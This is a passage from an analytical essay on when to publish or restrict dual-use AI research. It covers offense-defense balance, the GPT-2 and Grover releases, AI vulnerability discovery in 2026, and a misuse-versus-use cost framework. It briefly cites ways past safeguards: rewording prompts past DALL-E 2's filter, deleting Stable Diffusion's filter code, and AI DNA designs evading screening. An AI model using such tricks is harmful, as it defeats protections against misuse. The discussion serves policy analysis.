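Checking every paper for possible misuse would take up a lot of scientists' time. Douglas therefore considers a division of moral labour, in which regulators or expert bodies judge the uses and scientists get on with science, much as a lawyer argues for a client and leaves the verdict to the court. This works only if regulators actually assess misuse. Research ethics committees, for example, usually look at how a study treats its human subjects, not at what others might do with the results. Even with good regulators, scientists could quickly check the rare cases where the danger is clear and severe, and doing so might prevent a disaster. Douglas tentatively concludes that scientists must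 at least consider misuse in those cases. This seems right, though the duty is modest because it leaves open what researchers should do if they find a danger.

### Prudence and openness in the Montréal Declaration

The prudence and democratic participation principles conflict less in the full text of the Montréal Declaration (2018) than Whittlestone and Ovadya's contrast suggests. The call for openness covers AI research in general, whereas the prudence principle would restrict access only to a system's algorithm, the steps it uses to turn data into a result. The declaration ranks neither principle above the other and says that, as a general rule, the scope of one principle sets the limits of another. It can reasonably be read as keeping research open except where the conditions for prudence apply. Similarly, it asks public authorities to open the code they use for decisions unless misuse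 would carry a high risk of serious danger.

This reading has two difficulties. First, a detailed paper may describe the algorithm well enough for others to rebuild it, in which case a laboratory can't keep the algorithm closed while sharing the research openly. Second, restriction requires misuse to be both very likely and a danger to health or safety, so the principle doesn't clearly cover a likely flood of fake product reviews. Nor does it clearly cover an unlikely catastrophe, which is what many people who favour restricting AI research worry about.

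### Precaution and irreversibility

When a model's danger is uncertain, waiting seems safer because nobody can undo a release, whereas a laboratory that withholds a harmless model loses only some time. This reasoning follows the precautionary principle, which recommends avoiding possible serious harm without waiting for proof.

Crootof warns that a strong version of the precautionary principle would become a "paralyzing principle", since nobody can accurately predict how people will adapt or misuse an advance in AI. Withholding research can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies because a better diagnostic tool wasn't released. A rule against any choice with unknown and irreversible effects would therefore forbid both withholding the tool and releasing it. Irreversible steps are also often harmless, as when someone publishes an unremarkable conference paper.

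A narrower kind of precaution avoids these objections. Miller and Selgelid imagine a researcher who discovers a simple method for turning a microbe into a threat on the scale of smallpox. They would restrict the information until a vaccine or treatment was widely available, but share it in confidence with scientists who could develop one. In this case the researcher can name the harm, and scientists can use the delay to protect people from it. A laboratory that can say only that its model might have bad effects has a much weaker case for withholding it, though it could still start by offering the model as a hosted service, which it can shut down.

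The strong principle fails, but Crootof doesn't conclude that researchers should simply publish. Crootof wants them to agree on principles before they have to decide about a particular release, because political and commercial incentives favour immediate, concrete benefits over distant, diffuse risks.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Many people think it is pointless to refrain from doing something if someone else will do it anyway. *Making No Difference* (2019), Pomona College's course notes on the philosopher Jonathan Glover's argument about this excuse, gives the example of someone who wishes a chemical weapons laboratory did not exist but takes a job there because another applicant would otherwise fill it. In AI, people use the excuse when the work is already public, when they expect other researchers to publish it soon, and when they think wrongdoers will discover it themselves.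 The excuse is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

If the work is already public, nobody can make it secret again, and repeating it usually adds little risk. Ian Ramshaw, one of the mousepox scientists, argued that so much dangerous biology was already in print that censorship had come too late. Miller and Selgelid answer that it matters whether the information is scattered through the literature or someone has collected it and explained how to make a weapon from it. The same applies to AI when someone turns a published technique into an app anyone can use.

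If the work is expected soon but is not yet public, researchers can still affect whether and when it comes out. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a researcher should then ignore the likelihood that another group will publish, and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, several laboratories could each publish something that all of them would prefer to withhold, because each expects the others to publish. Their predictions would be correct only because they all reasoned the same way.

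Shevlane and Dafoe would also ignore the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. Ignoring it makes sense when a series of small steps together leads to something dangerous, because the field could still stop. Their position goes too far if it means treating a paper as dangerous for repeating what anyone can already download.

Douglas gives further reasons why one researcher's restraint may matter. Any of the flu researchers who paused their experiments in 2012 could have broken the pause, so each helped it last a year. Small delays can add up, because later discoveries build on earlier ones. A scientist may also have reason not to join a group that together does wrong, even if the group would do the same damage without them. Many people think about their own carbon emissions this way.

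The rule is limited because a researcher who decides as if for the whole field does not control what others publish. In 1939 Szilard could not persuade Joliot's team to keep quiet about fission. If a rival is certain to publish next week, a researcher who withholds the work loses credit and delays publication of the result by a week at most. The rule is still useful for deciding which norm to support and whether to call the rival. It can also lead to publication, since a researcher may want the whole field to publish.

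Shevlane and Dafoe take into account that publication does less harm if wrongdoers would discover the work themselves. A norm among scientists does not constrain a government that uses its own AI researchers to run disinformation campaigns. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging the harm by the most capable wrongdoers, because many others have less talent and computing power.

The two master's students who released a replica of GPT-2 used the same excuse. Other groups had replicated the model but held their copies back, so the students helped make their own prediction come true. In their defence, holding back would have gained only a few weeks unless Salesforce had also held back its model.

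### The case against restriction

People can accept that research sometimes does harm and still think restricting it is usually worse. Oppenheimer, quoted in *Dual dual-use research of concern* (Satyanarayana, 2011), said that a scientist must believe "it is of the highest value to share your knowledge". Miller and Selgelid argue that free inquiry includes communication, because people look for the truth by testing their reasons on one another. Universities exist partly to protect free inquiry, even when the results embarrass a government. Douglas points out, however, that a right against state interference doesn't settle how scientists should use their freedom. It can be wrong for a government to ban a paper and also wrong for its author to publish it.

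Openness also lets outsiders check the work. Other researchers can't repeat an experiment without the methods, and defenders may need the details as much as attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe add that open research shows the public some of what laboratories are doing, which it needs to know to hold them to account for safety. Miller and Selgelid point out that biotechnology companies often keep discoveries secret, which stops outsiders from misusing them but also from noticing when the research is dangerous.

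The benefits lost through restriction are easy to underestimate, because nobody can name the people who would have built something useful. Bostrom thinks society may invest too little in finding and spreading information even after counting all the hazards. Shevlane and Dafoe leave economic growth, scientific progress and international cooperation out of their analysis of security, but say these could outweigh the harm even where publication helps attackers more than defenders. Miller and Selgelid argue that progress does not require complete openness, since science has advanced quickly without ever having it. They concede that science might have advanced faster with more openness, and that considerable openness may still be necessary.

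Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that restriction can also concentrate power in wealthy nations and a few research groups. Crootof argues that closed publication systematically favours large institutions over small ones. Those who keep access can use and improve the capability and decide who else gets it, and they may exaggerate the danger to protect that position. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that insiders get much of their power from access to secrets and so naturally see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz even thought that openness about technology would make a country militarily stronger in peacetime.

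Concentration of power is a serious objection to withholding the weights of a frontier model. It is a weaker objection to withholding a paper, because few laboratories could afford to build the model from the paper. This argument for release is therefore strongest for weights, but nobody can recall weights once they are released. Sharing them with selected outsiders reduces the concentration, as Crootof notes of OpenAI's partnerships. The developer still chooses the outsiders, however, and, as Zellers's group found, decides what they get.

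Bostrom suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for refusing all restrictions is itself an information hazard, which he calls a norm hazard. The norms that support truth-seeking and honest reporting may decay if people allow convenient exceptions. Connor Leahy used similar reasoning when he decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, but he wanted to protect a new norm of caution. The weight of such an argument depends on which norm is more fragile and which would be harder to rebuild. In 2019 openness was long established in machine learning and caution had barely begun, so releasing the model probably threatened caution more than withholding it threatened openness.

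## When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Research that helps a criminal commit fraud may also help a bank stop it. Anyone deciding whether to publish such work needs to know which of them it would help more. Scholars of international relations use the term "offense-defense balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending, and they have studied how technologies such as the machine gun affect it. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the term to knowledge, where publication favours defence if it prevents more misuse than it makes possible.

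### What attackers gain

Attackers gain nothing from a paper if they would have had the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it themselves or by learning it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this "counterfactual possession". It may apply to only part of the work. For example, a government's disinformation unit might be able to rebuild a model from a published paper but never have thought of the idea behind it on its own.

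Attackers must also be able to use the work. Whether they find and understand it depends partly on where the researcher publishes and how clearly they write. Some publications contain everything needed to do harm, while others are useless without a large investment and much more knowledge. A paper without code is hard for unskilled people to apply, though other researchers often build on it and make it easier.

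Attackers can sometimes use knowledge that was meant for defence. For example, a forger who knows how a detector recognises fake text can learn to evade detection. Defenders can sometimes learn from knowledge of attacks too, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

It follows that publication helps some attackers much more than others. The least capable can't apply the work, and the most capable could have discovered it without help. Those who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The size of the zone depends on the knowledge:

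- If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, even very capable attackers gain from reading about it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Einstein case".
- If the publication includes a program that carries out the attack, almost anyone can use it. They call this the "script kiddie" case, after the slang for unskilled hackers who run other people's programs.

Each part of a research project helps a different group of attackers. A new idea helps capable attackers who were close to finding it but couldn't have done so alone. Code helps less capable attackers, since an expert could rewrite it from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford to train the model. OpenAI's decision to withhold the largest GPT-2 model kept it from people who lacked the skill or money to reproduce it, but did much less to stop a well-funded propaganda agency.

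### What defenders gain

A publication can give defenders an idea for a solution or alert them to a problem. As with attackers, the benefit is small if they would have known anyway. An alert is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters, but redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse. In AI, the defenders are often large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and are more likely than most attackers to make the discovery themselves. That weakens the case for publishing to help them, although smaller defenders may still need it.

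Even when the knowledge is new to defenders, it reduces harm only if they can use it to prevent or limit attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe consider how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread. A solution is more likely if the weakness is superficial than if it is fundamental to how the system works. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop or deter it, but some attacks are so powerful that they overwhelm any defence. A solution is easy to spread when one company can change its own website, but hard when millions of people have to replace equipment or change their habits.

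Publication helps defenders less when a fix is hard to spread. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices, hotels and apartment buildings use. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. In computer security, publishing a weakness usually leads to a repair, but here somebody would have had to visit each building and change the locks.

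When more harm is at stake, publication can do more good or more damage. For example, publishing a flaw in Facebook can help or hurt much more than publishing one in a small website.

### Three cases compared

The table applies these factors to a flaw in ordinary software, a dangerous virus, and a model that imitates human writing or speech.

| | Software flaw with a possible patch | Virus without a vaccine | Model that writes or speaks like a person |
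|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful | Less often, if it took a scientific discovery | Some governments would; many fraudsters would not |
| Can they use it? | Easily, once someone writes a program for it | Only with laboratory skills and materials | Easily, if they have the weights and simple tools |
| Is there a good defence? | Yes, often within weeks | Perhaps not for decades; HIV still has no vaccine | Only a partial one, because detectors make mistakes |
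| What does it cost to spread? | Little, if software updates itself | A lot, because a new vaccine has to reach whole populations | A lot, because people must change how they judge what they read and hear |

The usual argument for disclosing software flaws depends on there being a patch. Without one, telling more people about a flaw mostly helps those who want to exploit it. The same reasoning can favour publishing work on a virus if scientists could use it to develop a treatment reasonably soon.

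AI that imitates people is harder to defend against because it exploits habits that people have good reasons to keep. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, which is normally sensible. A company could check each call for artificial speech, but Shevlane and Dafoe note that this might require monitoring conversations, using a lot of computing power and tolerating false alarms. Some researchers have suggested warning the public about fake text, but readers who become more suspicious may also stop believing things that are true.

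Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this conclusion on reasoning about what AI misuse is usually like, without counting publications or measuring harm. The comparison with computer security is convincing, but "a significant fraction" is vague. AI research is also too varied for one answer. For example, a model that finds software flaws has more in common with the first column of the table than with the third.

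### The case for giving defenders the tools

The researchers who built the fake news generator Grover thought the lessons of computer security did apply. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) uses threat modelling, in which defenders study a system from an attacker's point of view. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers argued that Grover wasn't yet good enough to do much damage, because propagandists would need a lot of human labour to keep its articles on message. He also argued that serious adversaries wouldn't need Grover, since its largest version cost only $35,000 to train and they could afford to train a bigger model. Researchers, however, needed the weights. With further training, Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy. Zellers thought a restricted service would either fail to prevent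 misuse or hamper the research.

Zellers's point about serious adversaries weakens his point about detection. Packt Hub's *GROVER*, citing the team's paper, reports that the detector was about 90% accurate when it was the same size as the generator. Accuracy rose above 98% when the detector was larger, but fell below 81% when the generator was larger. So the published detector would work worst against the adversaries Zellers worried about most. Shevlane and Dafoe add that when the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the articles that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter their propaganda in the same way.

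Defenders can train larger models too, and they would learn less about the threat if nobody shared models. But this is a stronger argument for sharing a generator with researchers than for giving it to everyone. At first, Zellers's team shared its generator with more than 30 research teams rather than the public. Zellers also wanted the field to agree on norms that would discourage releasing an attack before a defence was available.

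According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI's delay by arguing that language models were not dangerous. When he released Salesforce's model in September 2019, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares the release to information security research, where researchers need access to tools to expose and guard against misuse. Salesforce consulted outside experts before the release and gave an email address for discussing the model. It described its detector only in a later post, *A Language Detector for Identifying Machine Generated Text*.

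Socher was right that people can't study a model they can't use. But the analogy to security research fails when it comes to fixing the problems they find. A security researcher who finds a flaw can usually expect someone to repair it, but when a researcher shows that a model writes convincing fake reviews, nobody can fix the problem for every reader.

Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, but a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". To explain when each is right, Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Open-source programmers publish their code because they expect it to help defenders a lot and attackers very little. Armies expect the opposite, so they keep secrets. Swire treats disclosures that would help both sides as a problem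 of information sharing, and places information that would help neither in the public domain.

Secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden minefield may surprise an enemy once, but hackers can easily test a firewall or a popular program again and again, and learn what its makers tried to hide. That is a good reason not to rely on keeping a defence secret, but a much weaker reason to release a text generator. Withholding a generator keeps a tool from attackers, and they can't work out its weights by testing their victims. The argument against secrecy does apply to the filters on a hosted service, because users can probe them as often as they like.

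Swire found that disclosure is most useful when a system has many users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to adopt a defence. A developer who can contact the defenders privately therefore has less reason to tell everyone.

### Finding and repairing software flaws in 2026

Models that find software flaws should be a relatively easy case for defenders, since programmers can usually fix the flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let companies use its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also searched open-source software and reported flaws to the people who maintain it.

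People are finding flaws much faster than before. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January and 10,740 in August, as Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. The total for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026). It isn't clear how much of the increase is due to AI, because public records have no standard way of marking the flaws it finds. The counts also leave out flaws found but not yet disclosed, as Epoch AI points out.

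Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted by the security website Openwall (2026), the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. Timing explains part of the gap, since maintainers had had only a few weeks and the usual deadline is 90 days. But the gap was still large about five months into the project, when Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings and had reported about a tenth of them to maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421, which is still less than 2% of the findings.

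The delay begins with checking, because some of a model's findings are false or minor. Anthropic calls human review the limiting step, and it had withdrawn 245 of the findings in the ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most severe categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers were also dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to the company's May update as quoted on longform.social.

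Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected to Anthropic withholding the details and expecting people to trust it. Having to trust Anthropic is a real drawback of restricting the information, though publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would also help attackers. Anthropic could let outsiders check more of its work without that risk by keeping consistent totals and updating them more often.

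### Who benefits first

According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), attackers have so far exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws published in that period. Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, thinks that for now frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026).

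A low percentage is only partly reassuring, because it can fall when people disclose more flaws, even while the number of attacks rises. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Attackers have also had little time to exploit the most recently published flaws. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, but the number exploited within a month of publication stayed steady.

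Google's researchers think most of the increase comes from flaws that vendors had already disclosed and patched. They suggest that attackers may be using AI to learn from patches and announcements because this is easier than finding new flaws (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google*). Laurente-Ticong (2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*) reports that in November Google found an AI tool designed for this purpose. Attackers' use of defensive knowledge in this way makes the time between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous. In one case, an AI agent found a serious flaw in remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure.

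Organisations that get early access to the models and can act on what the models find therefore benefit first. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Mythos had found. Outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere suggested that rushed patches were breaking things, even at large organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, expect well-resourced defenders to gain while poorer organisations with old systems fall further behind. These organisations face better-equipped attackers but can't afford or operate the same defences.

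Shevlane and Dafoe argued for disclosing software flaws on the assumption that patches were easy to make and spread. That is less true when models find flaws faster than people can repair them. Reporting more flaws to an overworked maintainer may not get any more of them fixed, and publishing them before a fix exists exposes users. But holding findings back is also risky, because others, including attackers, may find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A developer with such models could do more for defenders by helping to check and repair the flaws it has already found than by finding thousands more.

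## How can the harm prevented be weighed against the use lost?

Most people use AI models for ordinary work, such as essays, spreadsheets or protein research, rather than for attack or defence. A restriction aimed at fraudsters usually limits these users too. So even when a release would help attackers more than defenders, whoever decides on a restriction still has to compare the harm it would prevent with the ordinary use that people would lose.

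Crootof listed ten factors for this comparison in 2019. They are easier to use in four groups:

| Question | Crootof's factors |
|---|---|
| What could go wrong, and for whom? | Source of the harm (misuse, an accident or a gradual change in society); who or what suffers it; type of harm |
| How bad would it be? | Magnitude; likelihood; permanence |
| Could anyone prevent or repair it? | Time frame; means of response; information and power asymmetries, such as whether victims would ever learn what had happened |
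| What would withholding cost? | Benefits forgone |

The list helps a laboratory notice what it might overlook. A team about to release a voice-cloning program, for example, might think of fraud but forget that victims could rarely trace a call to the program and claim compensation from its maker. But nine of the ten factors concern harm and only one concerns benefits, so a laboratory that just ticks them off will lean towards withholding. Crootof also mentions DREAD, a scoring method that some researchers recommend for machine learning. It rates an attack's damage, reliability, ease, reach and ease of discovery, but leaves out benefits. Crootof wants researchers to balance all ten factors but doesn't say how much weight each should get, and expects that the answer will rarely be clear-cut.

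### The Misuse Chain

It helps to ask first whether someone could stop the harm later, with less burden on everyone else. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a three-stage "Misuse Chain" in which someone obtains a capability, uses it to cause harm, and other people then respond. If the harm is a fake sexual image of a real person, the developer can stop its image generator from producing nudity, a social media company can find and remove the picture, and the police can prosecute whoever made it.

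The capability stage covers everything an attacker needs, not only the AI. An influence campaign needs believable social media accounts as well as text, so a platform can obstruct it by checking identities or charging a small fee per account. Withholding a research paper is also a measure at this stage, one that Anderljung and Hazell expect to be blunt but sometimes justified.

GPT-2 provides an example of the response stage. In 2019 a Harvard student used it to write 1,001 comments and submitted them to a public consultation in Idaho on Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them that a program had written them. Partly as a result, the US government's website for public comments added tests to keep out automated programs. This made the trick harder without restricting access to GPT-2. The law can also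 give companies a reason to prevent harm. In the United States, credit card holders can dispute unauthorised charges above $50, which encourages banks to invest in stopping fraud.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act at the later stages, because people know more by then. When a user asks a model for the best way to break into a network, the developer often can't tell a criminal from someone the network's owner has hired to test it, but police investigating a break-in can. That is why the law mostly punishes crimes instead of trying to make them impossible. Exceptions include consumer drones that stop at the edge of forbidden areas and treaty controls on chemicals used to make weapons.

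### Three conditions for restricting a capability

Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability under these conditions:

1. Measures at the later stages are not enough. It is very hard to defend against a nuclear weapon, for instance, so governments try to stop other countries from getting one.
2. The potential harm is high, either compared with the benefits or in absolute terms.
3. A targeted restriction exists, meaning one that hinders misuse much more than legitimate use.

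The paper joins these conditions with "and", which implies that all are necessary. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's own summary of the paper, requires only that "some or all" of them hold. The looser version makes more sense, because the conditions matter more in some cases than in others. The harms of DeepNude, an app made to remove the clothes from pictures of people, so clearly outweighed its benefits that nobody needed to look for a restriction that spared its legitimate users. But most of what a drug-discovery model does is valuable, so the size of the possible harm is a reason to spend more on designing a well-targeted restriction.

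Some measures at the capability stage burden users very little because they don't block anything. A developer can put an invisible watermark in the images its model makes, which helps platforms label them, or keep a log that lets police with a warrant trace a text to the person who requested it, though logging takes away some of users' privacy. Developers can also look for patterns across many requests, since someone who keeps asking for suspicious material is more likely to be misusing the model than someone who asks once.

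### Toxins, fake images and phishing

Anderljung and Hazell apply their framework to three cases, and the best place to intervene is different in each.

The first is toxins. In 2021 researchers used a drug-discovery program on an ordinary laptop to list more than 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours, including some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Defending the public against chemical weapons is difficult and punishment comes too late, so Anderljung and Hazell favour offering such programs only as a hosted service, with filters, logs and an approval process for researchers who need the blocked results. But they think controls on making the substances are probably even more important, because the molecules must be produced before they can harm anyone.

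Developers have mostly not adopted such restrictions. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,100 AI models for biology in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. Attention has moved to the companies that make DNA to order. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025, the journal version of the 2023 paper) gives the screening of these orders as an example of a restriction outside AI. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* explains that screening is appealing because an order reveals what the customer wants and who the customer is. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* points out that screening also works whether the AI model is open or closed.

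WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that researchers got AI designs past the screening software. They and the journal withheld some of the information and restricted who could get it. According to Hanke and colleagues, the software could be patched, and the designs showed too little activity in laboratory tests. So in this biology case, as with ordinary software flaws, the people who found the weakness could address it.

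In 2023, the filters meant to prevent fake images were crude. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, but a user could get a violent-looking scene by describing blood as red liquid. Users who had the weights of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, could switch off an early version's filter by deleting a few lines of code. Anderljung and Hazell therefore put more hope in watermarks and in detectors that the developer keeps private, and they wanted developers to wait for good detection before releasing a generator widely.

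Phishing is the hardest of the three to stop at the capability stage, because a scam message can look just like a marketing email. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that the best defence may be a better email filter, which can check whether the sender's address imitates one of the recipient's contacts without having to detect whether a machine wrote the message.

The later stages have not solved either problem. DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK government, treats AI's use in scams, fraud and sexual images made without consent as well established. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that restrictions on capabilities also become less feasible as more developers build advanced systems, and that society should put more effort into adapting to the capabilities that spread anyway.

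### Putting numbers on the tradeoff

Almost any attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they measure it by multiplying two ratios. The first compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use:

**Value Ratio** = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

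Harm and value both include effects on other people. If academics lose access to a model, for example, society loses their scrutiny of it. Preventing misuse can also make legitimate use more valuable. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would get 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in stopping it, which would make email much less useful.

The second ratio describes how well a restriction separates misuse from use:

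**Targetedness Ratio** = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The uses caught are the false positives, meaning legitimate uses that the restriction mistakes for misuse. The effect is the proportion of the harm or value that the restriction removes from whatever it catches. (A sentence in the 2023 paper defines this ratio the other way up, with the loss of use on top. The equation is the version to follow, because it gives better-aimed restrictions higher scores.)

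Multiplying the ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost. If the product is above 1, the harm prevented outweighs the value lost.

Suppose people use a model 1,000,000 times a year for legitimate purposes worth $10 each, and 100 times for frauds that cost $50,000 each. The legitimate uses are worth $10 million and the frauds cost $5 million, so the Value Ratio is 0.5. The developer could add a filter that flags 80% of the frauds and 1% of the legitimate uses. The filter removes 90% of the harm from the frauds it flags and all the value from the legitimate uses it flags, so its Targetedness Ratio is 80 ÷ 1 × 0.9 ÷ 1, or 72. The developer could instead withdraw the model, which would stop all the frauds and all the legitimate uses, giving a Targetedness Ratio of 1.

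| | Harm prevented | Value lost | Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $3.6 million | $0.1 million | 0.5 × 72 = 36 |
| Withdrawal | $5 million | $10 million | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

In this example, the filter is worth having but withdrawal is not. The filter stops 80 frauds and 10,000 innocent requests, so it is wrong about more than 99% of what it flags, but each fraud does as much harm as 5,000 uses do good. A high share of false positives is therefore not enough reason to reject a filter, although Anderljung and Hazell criticise image filters for probably producing many more false positives than true ones. The calculation leaves out the cost of building and running the filter, which would have to be under $3.5 million a year for the filter to be worthwhile.

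Recent filters can be far more selective than the one in the example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a filter at Anthropic that refused 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it and found no single trick that got fully detailed answers to all eight of their forbidden questions. An earlier version refused 0.38% of traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which the paper says limited its use. If almost all the traffic is legitimate, these refusal rates are close to an upper limit on the false positive rate.

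A detector can also be too weak to help much. One that OpenAI released in 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Even if every AI-written message were a scam, its true positive rate would be less than 3 times its false positive rate, compared with 80 times for the filter in the example.

Checking who is asking can make restrictions more targeted. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes sorting a model's answers into categories and checking whether the user has the credentials for each. A virologist could then get an answer that the model would refuse to give someone without those credentials. Without a way to identify users, a restriction meant for a few people can apply to everyone. In June 2026, for example, the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic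 couldn't reliably tell which users weren't US persons, so it had to restrict access for all users, according to *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*.

### Adding a rare disaster

Now suppose the same model, with the same million ordinary uses and hundred frauds, also brings a 1% chance each year of a disaster that costs $10 billion, and that withdrawing the model would prevent it. The expected cost of the disaster is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. Withdrawal now prevents $105 million of expected harm for the same $10 million of lost use, so the ratio of harm prevented to use lost rises from 0.5 to 10.5.

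Withdrawal may still not be the best choice. A ratio above 1 means only that a restriction is better than doing nothing, so the developer should also compare withdrawal with the filter. Withdrawal would prevent the remaining $1.4 million of fraud, plus whatever disaster risk the filter misses, but it would cost another $9.9 million in lost use. That extra cost is worth it if the filter removes 72% of the disaster risk, as it does with fraud, but not if the filter removes more than 91.5%. A filter would struggle to reach that level, since someone planning a disaster may try harder than a petty fraudster to get around it.

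The disaster dominates the result even though it probably won't happen in any given year. Withdrawal breaks even when the chance of disaster is 0.05%, or one in 2,000, so two people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the chance is one in 1,000 and the other thinks it is one in 4,000. Experience with the model won't settle their disagreement quickly, because both would expect several years without a disaster.

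Leaving out rare disasters would be worse, because it would treat their probability as zero. But anyone can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem shared by the strong precautionary principle. The developer should therefore give the result with and without the disaster, and state how probable the disaster would have to be to change the decision.

### How good are the guesses?

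Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the chance that an individual or a very small group will cause an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimate combines how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would try, how often they would be caught, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti puts the yearly chance at 0.15% now, rising to 1.0% if AI gave substantial help with both laboratory work and planning and nobody took further precautions. That increase would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion.

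The range around the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, a more than 80-fold difference. Eleven reviewers, some of them experts and some "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records, gave typical estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. In a separate study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. The fact that these figures are fairly close is weaker support than it seems, because the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the larger study, also helped with Righetti's survey, and there have been too few such attacks to check the estimates against.

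People who agree about a danger can still disagree about the remedy. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters about AI that could help moderately skilled attackers build very destructive self-spreading programs. Their median estimate of the chance of an attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed such AI was widely available. But the experts disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

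All these studies estimate the danger from a capability that exists somewhere in the world. A company that withdraws its model removes only the danger that people couldn't recreate with other models, known as the marginal risk. Legitimate users can also switch to other models, so less use is lost than it first appears.

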